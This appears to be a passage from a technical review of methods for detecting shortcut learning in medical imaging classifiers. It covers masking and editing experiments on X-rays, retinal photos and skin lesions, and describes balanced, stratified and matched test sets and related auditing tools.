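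| Move or swap a suspect feature | The anatomy and the diagnosis | The model relies on the feature | The model makes little use of it |
| Re-frame or re-scale the image | The tissue and the diagnosis | The model depends on position, size or borders | The model tolerates changes of that size |

Removing a feature from an image may not reveal a shortcut if the model has other evidence for the same answer. Suppose a model's log odds for a disease start at −2 and rise by 3 if it detects diseased tissue and by another 3 if it detects a text marker. A patient with both has log odds of 4, or a probability of 98%. Erasing the marker lowers this to 73%, so the model still makes the right diagnosis. Adding the marker to a healthy patient's image raises the probability from 12% to 73%, a false alarm. It is therefore worth testing both changes, removing a suspect feature from the class that has it and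 adding it to the class that lacks it.

### Chest X-rays without the lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested the first two interventions on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. The networks had to detect five findings: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, pleural effusion, pneumothorax and atelectasis (lung tissue that has lost its air). Using lung outlines drawn by software, the team made five versions of each image:

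- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs
- only the rectangle around the lungs

They trained five networks on each version and tested them on every version. For effusion, networks trained and tested on the same version had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93. Even with the whole rectangle blacked out, which removes most of the chest, the lowest AUC for any finding was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion. The edges of the images therefore contained a lot of information about the diagnosis, more than those three facts could provide.

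The networks trained on full images are the better test of what a network relies on. For all five findings, they did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. When the images showed only the lungs, cut out along their outline, the networks' AUC for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia was close to chance or below it. It rose considerably when the team kept the whole rectangle around the lungs, which suggests that the networks used something beside or between the lungs.

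The area outside the lung outline can contain real signs of disease, since it includes the heart and may include the pleural space, where the fluid in an effusion collects. To see how far from the lungs the evidence extended, Sourget and colleagues gradually enlarged the blacked-out area. For most findings, the AUC dropped most sharply only when the black area covered most of the image. For pneumonia, it stayed above chance until the whole image was black. This is strong evidence that the networks could use features far from the lungs, though it doesn't identify those features.

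The team also asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 images, three for each combination of finding and version. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five findings, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because only the lungs were missing. The comparison is a little unfair, since the resident had not practised on thousands of masked X-rays as some of the networks had. Still, the resident's result makes it unlikely that the networks succeeded mainly by using signs that doctors would recognise.

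If the networks had learned shortcuts specific to PadChest, they should do worse on another collection. On 22,004 X-rays from the NIH, the networks trained on images without lungs had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for those trained on full images. However, all the NIH test images were full X-rays, and the networks trained on images without lungs had not been trained on any images with lungs. Networks trained on only the lungs also did badly, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.60. Part of the drop could therefore come from testing the networks on a different kind of image from those they were trained on.

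### A heart and a pacemaker

Sourget and colleagues used SHAP to make a map for one patient with an enlarged heart. SHAP covers many combinations of image regions to estimate how much each region contributes to the prediction. The map highlighted the heart and a pacemaker, so the network may have used both the disease and a shortcut. The pacemaker is a shortcut because pacemakers are more common in people with heart disease but don't enlarge the heart, and many people with an enlarged heart don't have one.

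SHAP hides parts of the image, so a SHAP map is somewhat better evidence of what the network relies on than a gradient map, but it is still an estimate for single images. Removing the pacemaker from an X-ray without changing the heart, then adding one to the X-ray of a person with a normal heart, would show how much the pacemaker matters on its own. When the team blacked out the lungs, SHAP highlighted areas at the edge of the image that they saw no reason for the network to use.

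### Eye photographs and the optic disc

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye taken with three cameras. The task was to detect glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Doctors compare the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with that of the cup, a hollow at the disc's centre. The table gives the AUC of networks trained and tested on the same version of the images.

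| Version of the photograph | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Disc blacked out along its outline | 0.58 |
| Rectangle around the disc blacked out | 0.44 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only the rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |

This is roughly what one would expect from networks that use the disc. But a network might also use the size of the disc, which varies between people and populations and is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. To test this, the team enlarged the masks for only one of the two classes. For networks trained on the disc alone, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0. The photographs and diagnoses had not changed, so the size of the visible area was enough to separate the classes perfectly.

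The networks that saw only the disc may therefore have reached their AUC of 0.78 partly by using the outline of the cut-out. The AUC was lower, at 0.64, when a rectangle hid the disc's exact shape. Neither result shows that the networks trained on full photographs relied on disc size, because those images had no cut-out edge.

The camera is another possible shortcut. SHAP highlighted the borders of the eye, where the cameras differ. For example, one adds text and another crops the edge. No one changed the borders to see whether the predictions changed. In images without the disc, the AUC was close to chance even though the borders were still visible, which is some evidence against a strong camera shortcut. A direct test would be to put the borders from one camera on photographs from another.

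The team also compared the internal features of the network trained on full photographs before and after masking the photographs. Blacking out the disc left the features almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means that two sets of features point in the same direction). Keeping only the disc reduced the similarity to 0.69. The difference may only reflect how much of the picture each mask removed, so comparing features does not replace checking the predictions.

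### Moving a coloured patch between classes

The best example of adding and removing a feature comes from photographs of skin lesions. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used 19,298 benign images and 2,506 malignant ones from the ISIC archive. Nearly half of the benign images contained a coloured patch for calibrating the camera, and none of the malignant ones did.

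They trained a standard classifier on these images and then edited the test set. They removed patches by inpainting, in which a second network fills the gap with plausible skin. They also added patches by copying them from benign images into malignant ones, leaving out images where the patch covered part of the lesion.

| Edit | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Patch removed from benign images | 99.9% | 78.8% |
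| Patch added to malignant images | 88.6% | 19.1% |

Removing the patch raised the classifier's malignancy score for 99.7% of the benign images, but most scores stayed below the threshold because the lesions themselves looked harmless. Adding the patch to malignant images reduced accuracy far more, as in the example with the text marker. These errors were also more dangerous, because the classifier missed most of the cancers.

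Nauta and colleagues checked whether the edits could explain these results. When they filled random ellipses in images without patches, the share of cancers detected fell only from 90.2% to 87.0%, and some of those ellipses had covered part of a lesion. They also filled the exact area that each added patch had covered in the malignant images. This did not produce the large drops, which suggests that the patches caused them, not the loss of the skin underneath. In a few cases the random ellipses covered ruler marks and lowered the classifier's malignancy score, which may point to another shortcut, since rulers are more common in photographs of cancers.

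### Changing the frame around the lungs

In their June 2026 study of framing sensitivity, Batchuluun and colleagues used four classes of chest X-ray: normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and other lung opacity. They measured how often a small rotation changed the predicted class and what share of the heat in the class activation map fell outside the lungs.

They also trained classifiers to reduce this share. A second network learned to distinguish the classifier's heatmaps from real lung outlines, and the classifier was penalized whenever the second network succeeded. The results below are for DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier. The F1 score combines the share of cases found with the share of positive calls that are correct.

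| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with lung outlines |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Predictions changed by rotation | 11.8% | 9.8% |
| Heat outside the lungs | 32.5% | 27.0% |

In the other eight networks, heat outside the lungs fell by a similar amount, 5.0 to 5.5 percentage points. The training rewarded maps that looked like lungs, so a drop was almost guaranteed and doesn't necessarily mean that the classifiers relied less on the surroundings. Each cell of the map also responds to parts of the image outside the block it covers, so a network could move its heat into the lungs and still use a marker outside them.

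The rotation result is more independent evidence, though the change was only two points. It is also hard to interpret because of how the team balanced the classes. They added flipped, rotated, brightened or blurred copies to the two smallest classes, COVID-19 and viral pneumonia, until each had 5,000 images. About 73% of the viral pneumonia images were altered copies. The other two classes had none, so the model could have learned to use tilt or blur as a clue to the diagnosis. The team made the copies before dividing the data, so versions of the same X-ray could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

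A more direct test would change only what surrounds the lungs. Batchuluun and colleagues propose such a test but report no results from it.

Two months later, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, measured how much the maps themselves changed after a slight rotation, a crop, a change in brightness or added noise. If H is the original map and H′ the map of the altered image, their stability score is

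RS = 1 − Σ |H − H′| / Σ H

where the sums run over all pixels. For DenseNet-121, the score rose from 0.694 with ordinary training to 0.756 with a new training method that penalised the classifier if more heat fell outside the lungs than inside. The score needs care with rotations and crops. If the heat follows a lesion to its new position, the model has behaved correctly, but the pixel-by-pixel difference will be large unless researchers first move the second map back.

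The new method also altered the lungs in three ways. Blurring weakened the texture, shuffling 16 tiles disrupted the shapes, and halving the brightness reduced the intensity. The method penalized the classifier if one of these changes lowered its score much more than the others. This could be useful for ultrasound, where gain changes brightness but not anatomy. However, the altered copies were also black outside the lungs, so each drop in the score included the effect of losing the surroundings.

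The June and August studies used the same formula, dataset and type of network, but with ordinary training, the share of heat inside the lungs was 67.5% in the June study and 90.4% in the August one. The studies also report identical counts of correct and incorrect predictions in each class for the network with ordinary training. Until someone explains the difference, the figures are not a reliable estimate of how much heat falls outside the lungs.

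### Adding one disease and watching the others

Researchers can also edit an image to add a disease that should not affect a particular prediction. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an image editor that does this for chest X-rays. The editor adds noise to a real X-ray, then removes the noise in steps, guided by a text prompt such as "cardiomegaly". The edited X-ray keeps much of the patient's anatomy but includes the requested finding.

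Two readers examined 800 edited X-rays and considered 93% of them realistic. The requested finding was visible in 89% to 99% of images for the six findings the team went on to use. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so they may have overestimated how realistic the edited ones were.

Cooke and colleagues then took normal X-rays, added one finding to each, and recorded the output of four existing models for all six findings. To make the models comparable, they converted each probability into its percentile among that model's predictions for the whole collection. If a model detects each disease separately, adding a lung mass should raise its score for a mass and not change its score for a hernia.

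All four models failed this test to some extent. In ElixrB, a large Google model, the scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs (edema) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points after the team added other findings. Ark+, another large model, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 points. The models seem to have learned, in part, to recognise a sick patient. This shortcut is useful in hospital data because many diseases occur together.

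The size of these effects is uncertain. The editor often added more than the team requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of images when the prompt was edema and in 35% to 50% for the other prompts, so a higher score for an enlarged heart was often correct. Percentiles can also exaggerate a change. For a rare finding such as a hernia, nearly all probabilities are tiny, so a small increase can move an image past most of the others. The editor may also leave traces that people can't see. Passing a normal X-ray through the editor with a prompt for a normal chest would show how much of the change comes from editing alone.

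The researchers also trained a model on 65,315 real X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. Adding a finding to an X-ray now had much less effect on the model's scores for other findings, although adding a lung mass still raised the pneumonia score too much. The model also tended to miss a second disease, probably because each edited X-ray had only one requested finding. On PadChest, its AUC for five of the six findings was 1 to 11 points higher than that of a model trained only on real NIH images, but its AUC for lung masses was 1 point lower. The gains are consistent with the model using fewer shortcuts, but the much larger training set could also have contributed.

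### Why masking can mislead

As with the covered squares in the OSCAR experiments, a prediction may change because the altered image is unlike the training images, not because the network lost evidence. This could explain some of the near-chance results on X-rays that show only the lungs.

The simplest check is to cover random areas of equal size, and it works best if those areas have similar shapes and distances from the edge. Realistic fills also help because the picture still looks normal. But an inpainting network may continue a lesion into the gap if the mask leaves part of the lesion visible. Nauta and colleagues found that their masks did not always cover the whole coloured patch, so they enlarged the masks to prevent the network from painting the patch back in.

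A new network trained on masked images has seen black areas during training, but it may learn to use evidence that the original network did not. The AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia with the rectangle around the lungs blacked out shows that a network can learn to predict the label from the remaining pixels, but not that a network trained on full X-rays would use them.

Fills can also create a new shortcut if researchers use them in only one class. Nauta and colleagues replaced the coloured patches in the training images with artificial skin and retrained the classifier. All the fills were in benign images, so the classifier could have learned that artificial skin means a harmless lesion. They found little sign of this and suggest filling random areas in other images if it occurs. The retrained classifier performed well on test images with the patches removed, but adding patches to malignant images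 still reduced the share of cancers it detected from 83.9% to 51.2%. This may be because its training images no longer contained patches.

Blacking out an organ along its edge leaves its shape visible. A large heart can push into the outline of the left lung, and fluid can hide the bottom of a lung, so the shape of the blacked-out area may reveal the diagnosis. The experiment with enlarged disc masks shows how easily a network can use such information. Rectangular masks hide most of the shape, but their size and position can still differ between patients. One solution is to give each patient another patient's mask, chosen without regard to diagnosis and large enough to cover the organ. If the AUC then falls, the network was probably using the outline.

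Covering the main disease site does not remove all real evidence of disease. An X-ray with the lungs covered can still show the heart and fluid in the pleural space. In lung ultrasound, covering only the pleura would leave most of each B-line visible. Enlarging the mask step by step shows how far the evidence extends, and a doctor can check which signs remain in the masked images.

### A test of gain, depth and crop in ultrasound

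A lung ultrasound study could apply these lessons by changing the gain, depth and crop separately. New scans would provide the most convincing test. An operator would hold the probe in one place and record the patient at three gain settings and three depths, with two recordings at the usual settings to show how much predictions vary when the settings stay the same. Patients with and without the disease should get the same set of recordings, preferably on the same machines.

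If only saved images are available, software can imitate the changes. Ultrasound machines usually compress echo strength on a logarithmic scale, so a change in gain roughly adds a constant to every grey level:

new grey level = old grey level + 255 × g / D

where g is the change in gain and D is the range of echo strengths shown, both in decibels. With a range of 60 decibels, raising the gain by 6 adds about 25 of the 255 grey levels. Values above 255 become white and values below 0 become black, so large changes destroy detail. Machines also process images in other ways, which makes this an approximation.

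Depth is harder to imitate because software can't add tissue that the machine didn't record. It can turn a 15 cm deep image into a 10 cm one by removing the bottom third and enlarging the rest. A pleura 2 cm below the skin then moves from 13% to 20% of the way down the picture. This changes two things at once, so the test needs an intermediate version:

| Version | Tissue shown | Scale |
|---|---|---|
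| Original | 15 cm | Normal |
| Bottom third blacked out | Top 10 cm | Normal |
| Bottom third removed and the rest enlarged | Top 10 cm | 1.5 times larger |

Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of losing the deep tissue, and comparing the last two mostly shows the effect of scale. For the crop, researchers could black out a narrow strip on each side, which leaves the scale and brightness of the remaining tissue unchanged. They could also shift the whole scanned area within a larger black frame, which changes its position without removing any tissue.

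The direction in which the model's score changes helps distinguish a shortcut from the effect of poor image quality. Suppose the training images of COVID-19 patients had higher gain than the others. If the model uses gain as evidence, raising the gain should increase the COVID-19 score in healthy people, and lowering it should reduce the score in patients. If extreme settings merely make the disease hard to see, the model should become less certain in both groups. Researchers would first average the changes within each patient.

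The heat in the attribution maps should also move with the pleura when the depth changes, and the maps should match again once software corrects for the new scale. If the heat stays at the same height in the frame, the model may be relying on position. An experienced reader who doesn't know the diagnoses should check that the signs of disease are still visible, since VanBerlo and colleagues' altered images did not always preserve the clinical impression.

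With three settings at three levels each, changing one setting at a time requires seven versions of every image. This could miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, a pleura that is faint at low gain may become too small to detect when the depth is also large. Testing every combination requires 27 versions, which are easy to generate with software but probably too many to scan from one patient.

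## Tests that change the data

Researchers can mask or edit a suspect feature only if they know where it is, but many acquisition variables leave traces throughout the image. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to recognise which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from. Even when the images showed only the lungs, the heart and the large vessels, the best network had an F1 score of 99%, and its heatmaps covered the lungs and heart. Masking the highlighted region would have removed the anatomy along with the shortcut.

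The alternative is to change which patients are in the dataset and leave the images alone. If the choice of imaging machine is correlated with the diagnosis in one group of patients but not in another, a model that relies on the machine should do worse in the second group. Researchers need a record of which machine took each image, but they don't need to know how the machine affects the image.

### Predicting the diagnosis from the machine

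Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a disease and 100 without. Staff scanned 90 of the diseased patients and 10 of the healthy ones on machine A, and everyone else on machine B. The rule "machine A means disease" is right for 90% of patients, like the rule based on bedside scans in the earlier example.

The rule is an acquisition-only baseline, which predicts the diagnosis from acquisition variables without using the image. If p is the share of diseased patients scanned on machine A and q the share of healthy ones, its AUC is

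AUC = ½ + ½ (p − q)

In this case, that is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.90. With more variables, researchers can train a small model on a table of them.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) compares models that received different information, using 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital group. Fractures appeared in 3% of the X-rays.

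| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient data, such as age, sex and a recent fall | 0.79 |
| Hospital data, such as the scanner, department and order priority | 0.89 |
| All three | 0.91 |

The hospital data predicted fractures better than the image did, and adding the image to the hospital data made no difference. This may be partly because a doctor who suspects a fracture may mark the order as urgent, so the hospital data reflect the doctor's judgement. The images also contained much of the same information. Models could identify the scanner from the image with an AUC of 1.00 and the order's priority with an AUC of 0.79.

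A strong baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but showing that the image model uses it requires a test on different patients.

### Balanced sets and comparisons within one machine

At the invented hospital, researchers could build a balanced test set by keeping 10 diseased and 10 healthy patients from each machine. The rule is then right for 20 of the 40 patients, or 50%. They could also keep all the patients and calculate the AUC separately for each machine, which is called stratified evaluation. The rule gives every patient scanned on the same machine the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 on both machines.

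The two tests can give different results for a model that uses both the disease and the machine. Suppose a visible sign appears in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones on either machine. One model gives a point for the sign, another gives a point for machine A, and a third gives a point for each.

| What the model uses | AUC, all 200 patients | AUC, balanced set | AUC within each machine |
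|---|---|---|---|
| Machine only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sign only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Within each machine, a model that uses both the sign and the machine does as well as one that uses only the sign, because every patient from machine A gets the extra point and no patient from machine B does. So a good AUC within each machine shows that a model can detect the disease, but not that it ignores the machine. In the balanced set, healthy patients from machine A can tie with or outscore diseased patients from machine B, which lowers the AUC. The drop from 0.80 to 0.73 shows that the model relies on the machine.

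Both tests can leave researchers with very few patients. The balanced set keeps 40 of 200, and machine B scanned only 10 people with the disease. With 10 diseased and 90 healthy patients, a model that scores patients at random would have an AUC between about 0.31 and 0.69 in 95% of such samples. Weighting patients instead of discarding them uses the whole dataset, but the results still depend heavily on the 10 diseased patients from machine B.

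### Chest drains in two collections

The same kind of test works for shortcuts that come from treatment. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* reports such a test for pneumothorax, with chest drains as the suspected shortcut. The researchers trained classifiers on up to 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, half of them with a pneumothorax, and repeated the training on three different samples.

Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without. The researchers varied only how many of the pneumothorax images had a drain, and none of the other images had one. The CheXpert labels did not include drains, so two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled them by hand. A radiologist labelled the drains in the NIH images. The table gives the average AUC after training on 24,000 images.

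| Pneumothorax images in the test set | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

On CheXpert, the AUC was 8.0 points higher with drains than without. The gap had been 10.4 points after training on 4,000 images, so six times as much data reduced it only slightly. Classifiers that partly detect the drain would produce such a gap. However, the patients with drains may also have had larger collapses that were easier to see. This test cannot separate the two explanations, but editing the drains out of the images could.

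### Drains and scanners in MedCLIP

The small gap that Pedersen and colleagues found for MedCLIP between NIH images with and without drains is weaker evidence against a shortcut than it looks. They divided both the images with a pneumothorax and those without one by whether they had a drain. If they calculated the AUC within each drain group, as their counts suggest, detecting drains would not have helped a classifier, just as recognising machine A does not help among patients who were all scanned on machine A. The automatic labels also marked 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax as having drains. The researchers looked at five images and found that three labelled "no drain" did contain one.

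Their results for the two scanner manufacturers in PadChest are more suggestive. Philips machines took 78 of the 82 test images with a pneumothorax, but only about half of those without. By the formula above, the manufacturer alone would predict pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.73.

| Test images | Pneumothorax | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| Both manufacturers | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| Philips | 0.801 | 0.893 |
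| Imaging Dynamics | 0.852 | 0.917 |

For pneumothorax, the overall AUC is higher than the AUC within either manufacturer. These figures and the number of images in each group imply that the classifier correctly ranked about 95% of the pairs whose two images came from different manufacturers. A model that used the scanner would produce this pattern. For an enlarged heart, which was about equally common on both types of machine, the overall AUC lies between the AUCs for the two manufacturers.

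Even so, patients scanned on Philips machines may have been sicker in other ways that also raised their scores. The 0.852 figure is based on four patients with a pneumothorax, too few for the researchers to calculate a confidence interval.

Pedersen and colleagues also trained 17 classifiers on features from successive depths of the network and measured each one's confidence as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, noise spread over the image affected early layers, while small squares affected later ones. In PadChest, confidence in the pneumothorax predictions rose early, at the third block. In the NIH images, the confidence curves for images with and without a pneumothorax separated only at the thirteenth block. These depths are consistent with a scanner shortcut in PadChest and a drain shortcut in the NIH images, but the PadChest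 curves are unreliable because they are based on few cases.

### Matching patients on many variables

Balancing one variable at a time doesn't remove the effects of the others. Badgeley and colleagues therefore paired each fracture X-ray in their test set with a fracture-free X-ray from the most similar patient. They made several test sets this way, matching on more variables each time, and tested the same image model on all of them.

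| Variables matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model predicted fractures no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). It had apparently relied almost entirely on clues about the patient and the hospital. Matching only on age and sex, a common choice, would not have revealed this.

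One objection is that matching makes the task harder, since the patients without a fracture are now also frail people who have recently fallen. Badgeley and colleagues addressed this by testing a second model, which Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching. This check was less strict because fewer variables were available for the Adelaide patients, but it shows that a good fracture detector can still perform well after matching.

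The New York model was also unusually weak. Its training set contained only 572 images with a fracture. The team shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, summarised it in ten numbers and based the prediction on those numbers. These steps may have removed fine fracture lines. The result is strong evidence about this model, but it may not hold for fracture detectors in general.

### Changing the link during training

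Researchers can also train new versions of a model on datasets in which the link between the label and the machine is strong, weak or absent, as Zech and colleagues did with the pneumonia rates of two hospitals. At the invented hospital, the first dataset might have 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones on machine A, the second 70% and 30%, and the third equal shares. Every version needs the same number of training patients and the same balanced test set. If the AUC falls as the link gets stronger, models trained this way are prone to relying on the machine.

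Shortcut testing, the method developed by Brown and colleagues, instead varies how strongly the model encodes the suspect variable. It works as follows:

1. Give the diagnostic network a second output that predicts the variable, such as the patient's age, from the same internal features.
2. During training, multiply the gradients from this output by a chosen factor before they reach the shared layers. A positive factor adds age information to the features, a negative one removes it, and zero leaves an ordinary diagnostic model.
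3. Train many networks with different factors, then freeze each one and measure how accurately a probe can predict age from its features.
4. Measure how unevenly each network performs across ages.
5. Calculate the correlation between the results of steps 3 and 4.

For step 4, they fitted one curve showing how the chance of a positive prediction changes with age in patients who have the disease, and another for patients who don't. If β₁ and β₀ are the slopes of these curves per year, the unevenness is

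s = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2

The relative change over ten years is e^(10s) − 1. If s is 0.01, the difference is about 10.5% per decade, and if s is 0, there is no steady change with age.

For pleural effusion, they trained 125 networks on each of three datasets, one for each combination of 25 factors and five starting points. They excluded networks with an AUC below 0.8 from the correlations. They measured encoding by the probe's error, which is lower when a network contains more age information, so a negative correlation means that these networks performed less evenly.

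| Training data | Average age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | Close to 0 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The test detected the shortcut the researchers had strengthened and found none in the balanced data. It found a weak shortcut in the original data, where the age difference was small.

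Brown and colleagues also tested a separate model for skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model's performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. The correlation between age encoding and uneven performance across ages was −0.18 and not significant (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not the main cause, and suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that the training data had too few of them. These explanations are reasonable, but the evidence against a shortcut is weak because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

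The same steps could be used with scanner or hospital instead of age. The method works only if the chosen factors change the encoding over a wide range and each subgroup has enough patients to measure performance reliably. It tests whether performance depends on the encoded variable, but does not measure how much harm the shortcut causes.

### Screening for many variables with ShortKit-ML

Running several of these checks usually requires separate tools. ShortKit-ML, a software package from Cajas and colleagues, combines more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts and six for reducing them. Many of the detectors need only a model's exported features and each patient's diagnosis and value for the suspect variable. Because any one detector can be wrong, the package counts how many flag a shortcut.

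On artificial data with no shortcut, three detectors raised an alarm every time. Requiring at least 7 of 12 detectors to agree removed these false alarms. On features from CheXpert images, 6 to 8 of 13 detectors raised an alarm for sex, depending on the network that produced the features. Without the three unreliable detectors, 3 to 5 of 10 did.

Using several methods helped with race, which linear probes missed but several other detectors found. However, each detector gave the same result for age as for race in every network tested. Cajas and colleagues consider this a weakness of counting yes-or-no results, which can hide real differences between variables.

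The package makes it easier to screen for many variables at once, but someone still has to supply each variable's values. An alarm only suggests that a variable is encoded, so a matched or balanced test should follow.

### When nobody recorded the variable

Many datasets don't record the scanner or its settings, but researchers can look for their traces in the images. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, trained models on images whose pixels they had randomly rearranged. This destroys the anatomy but preserves the number of pixels at each brightness level. If a model can still predict the diagnosis, they attribute its success to the way the data were collected. They then estimate the model's AUC at another hospital:

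estimated external AUC = ordinary AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

They applied the same idea to heart recordings, lung sounds and clinical notes. The table shows some of the results. Differences of 0.01 are due to rounding.

| Training data | Ordinary AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
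| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans, scarring lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the ordinary AUC was 0.20 above the actual external AUC and the estimate was 0.04 below it. But the estimate was 0.18 too low for the electrocardiograms, and for CheXpert it was less accurate than the ordinary AUC.

One reason may be that brightness can be a real sign of disease. Fluid and inflammation make parts of a chest X-ray whiter, and this brightness remains after shuffling. In lung ultrasound, both the effect of gain and the extra brightness of B-lines would remain. However, models trained on shuffled data had an average AUC of only 0.52 on shuffled data from other sources, which supports the view that most of what they had learned was specific to the original collection. Shuffling cannot reveal reliance on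 text markers or drains, because it destroys their shapes.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built detectors for two features, contrast and sharpness. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, randomly split them in half, and changed the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could not use signs of disease, because all the X-rays were normal.

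The researchers then tested each detector, or "detective", twice on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group that had collected its positive and negative images at the same hospitals over the same period. On the original images, the detector's AUC for separating the two classes had to be close to 0.5. After the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one class, it had to separate them almost perfectly. All the detectors passed both tests, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.56 on the original images and perfect separation on the altered ones.

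The team then used the detectives on other COVID-19 collections. They also trained diagnostic models on COVIDx, which combines images from several sources, and on the Henry Ford images.

| Collection | Sharpness detective, AUC | Contrast detective, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Valencia region) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

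The diagnostic model trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. The Henry Ford model had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same three collections. An auditor who looked only at each model's results on its own test images would have chosen the COVIDx model.

The detectives were never applied to that model, so their results show only that contrast and sharpness were available as shortcuts. Other shortcuts in COVIDx could also have contributed to the drop. The first exam also relies on the assumption that the Henry Ford images have no such shortcut, because a detective that missed one could still pass.

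### A second X-ray device

Adding images from another device to the training data seems a sensible way to make a model less dependent on one machine. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, tested this with X-rays from two Spanish hospitals. They trained the same type of network three times on 300 images, half of them showing COVID-19:

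- 300 images from a Fujifilm device at hospital 1
- 150 Fujifilm images from each hospital
- 202 Fujifilm images from the two hospitals and 98 from a General Electric (GE) device at hospital 2

All three networks were tested on 94 other Fujifilm images from hospital 1. Adding images from the second hospital to the training data made no significant difference to the AUC. The network trained on images from both devices had an AUC 0.080 lower than the one trained only on images from hospital 1 (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.141). In the published Grad-CAM maps, the two networks trained only on Fujifilm images highlighted cloudy areas in the lungs of patients with COVID-19, while the network trained on images from both devices highlighted clinically meaningless areas outside the lungs.

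The change in the heatmaps is weak evidence that adding a device creates a shortcut, although Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues conclude that this network learned spurious relationships. Half of the images from each device showed COVID-19, so the device gave no clue to the diagnosis. The network also trained on about a third fewer Fujifilm images, which could have lowered its AUC on Fujifilm images and produced poor maps. Training another network on just the 202 Fujifilm images would show how much the smaller number mattered.

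The researchers also used images from hospital 2 to test the network trained only on images from hospital 1. Its AUC fell by 0.098 on Fujifilm images, 0.189 on Carestream images, and 0.335 on GE images, where it did no better than guessing. Fujifilm and Carestream devices convert X-ray exposure into brightness on a logarithmic scale, while the GE device uses a linear one. All the training images came from one device, so the network could not have learned to use the device as a sign of COVID-19, and its AUC may have fallen simply because the new images looked different.

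### What an external test can miss

A shortcut can work at more than one hospital, as DeGrave and colleagues found with COVID-19 X-rays, and an external test may then miss it. When all the NIH patients with a pneumothorax had drains, the classifiers trained on CheXpert had an AUC of 0.811, nearly the same as the 0.810 on the mixed CheXpert test set. On NIH patients without drains, the AUC was 0.655. A hospital that tested the classifiers mainly on patients with drains would have seen no problem. Checking how the suspect variable relates to the diagnosis at the second hospital would show whether the test can expose the shortcut.

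Performance may also fall because the patients differ between datasets. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that people under 40 made up 31.8% of its NIH subset, 19.1% of its CheXpert subset and 6.3% of its PadChest subset, where most patients were over 65.

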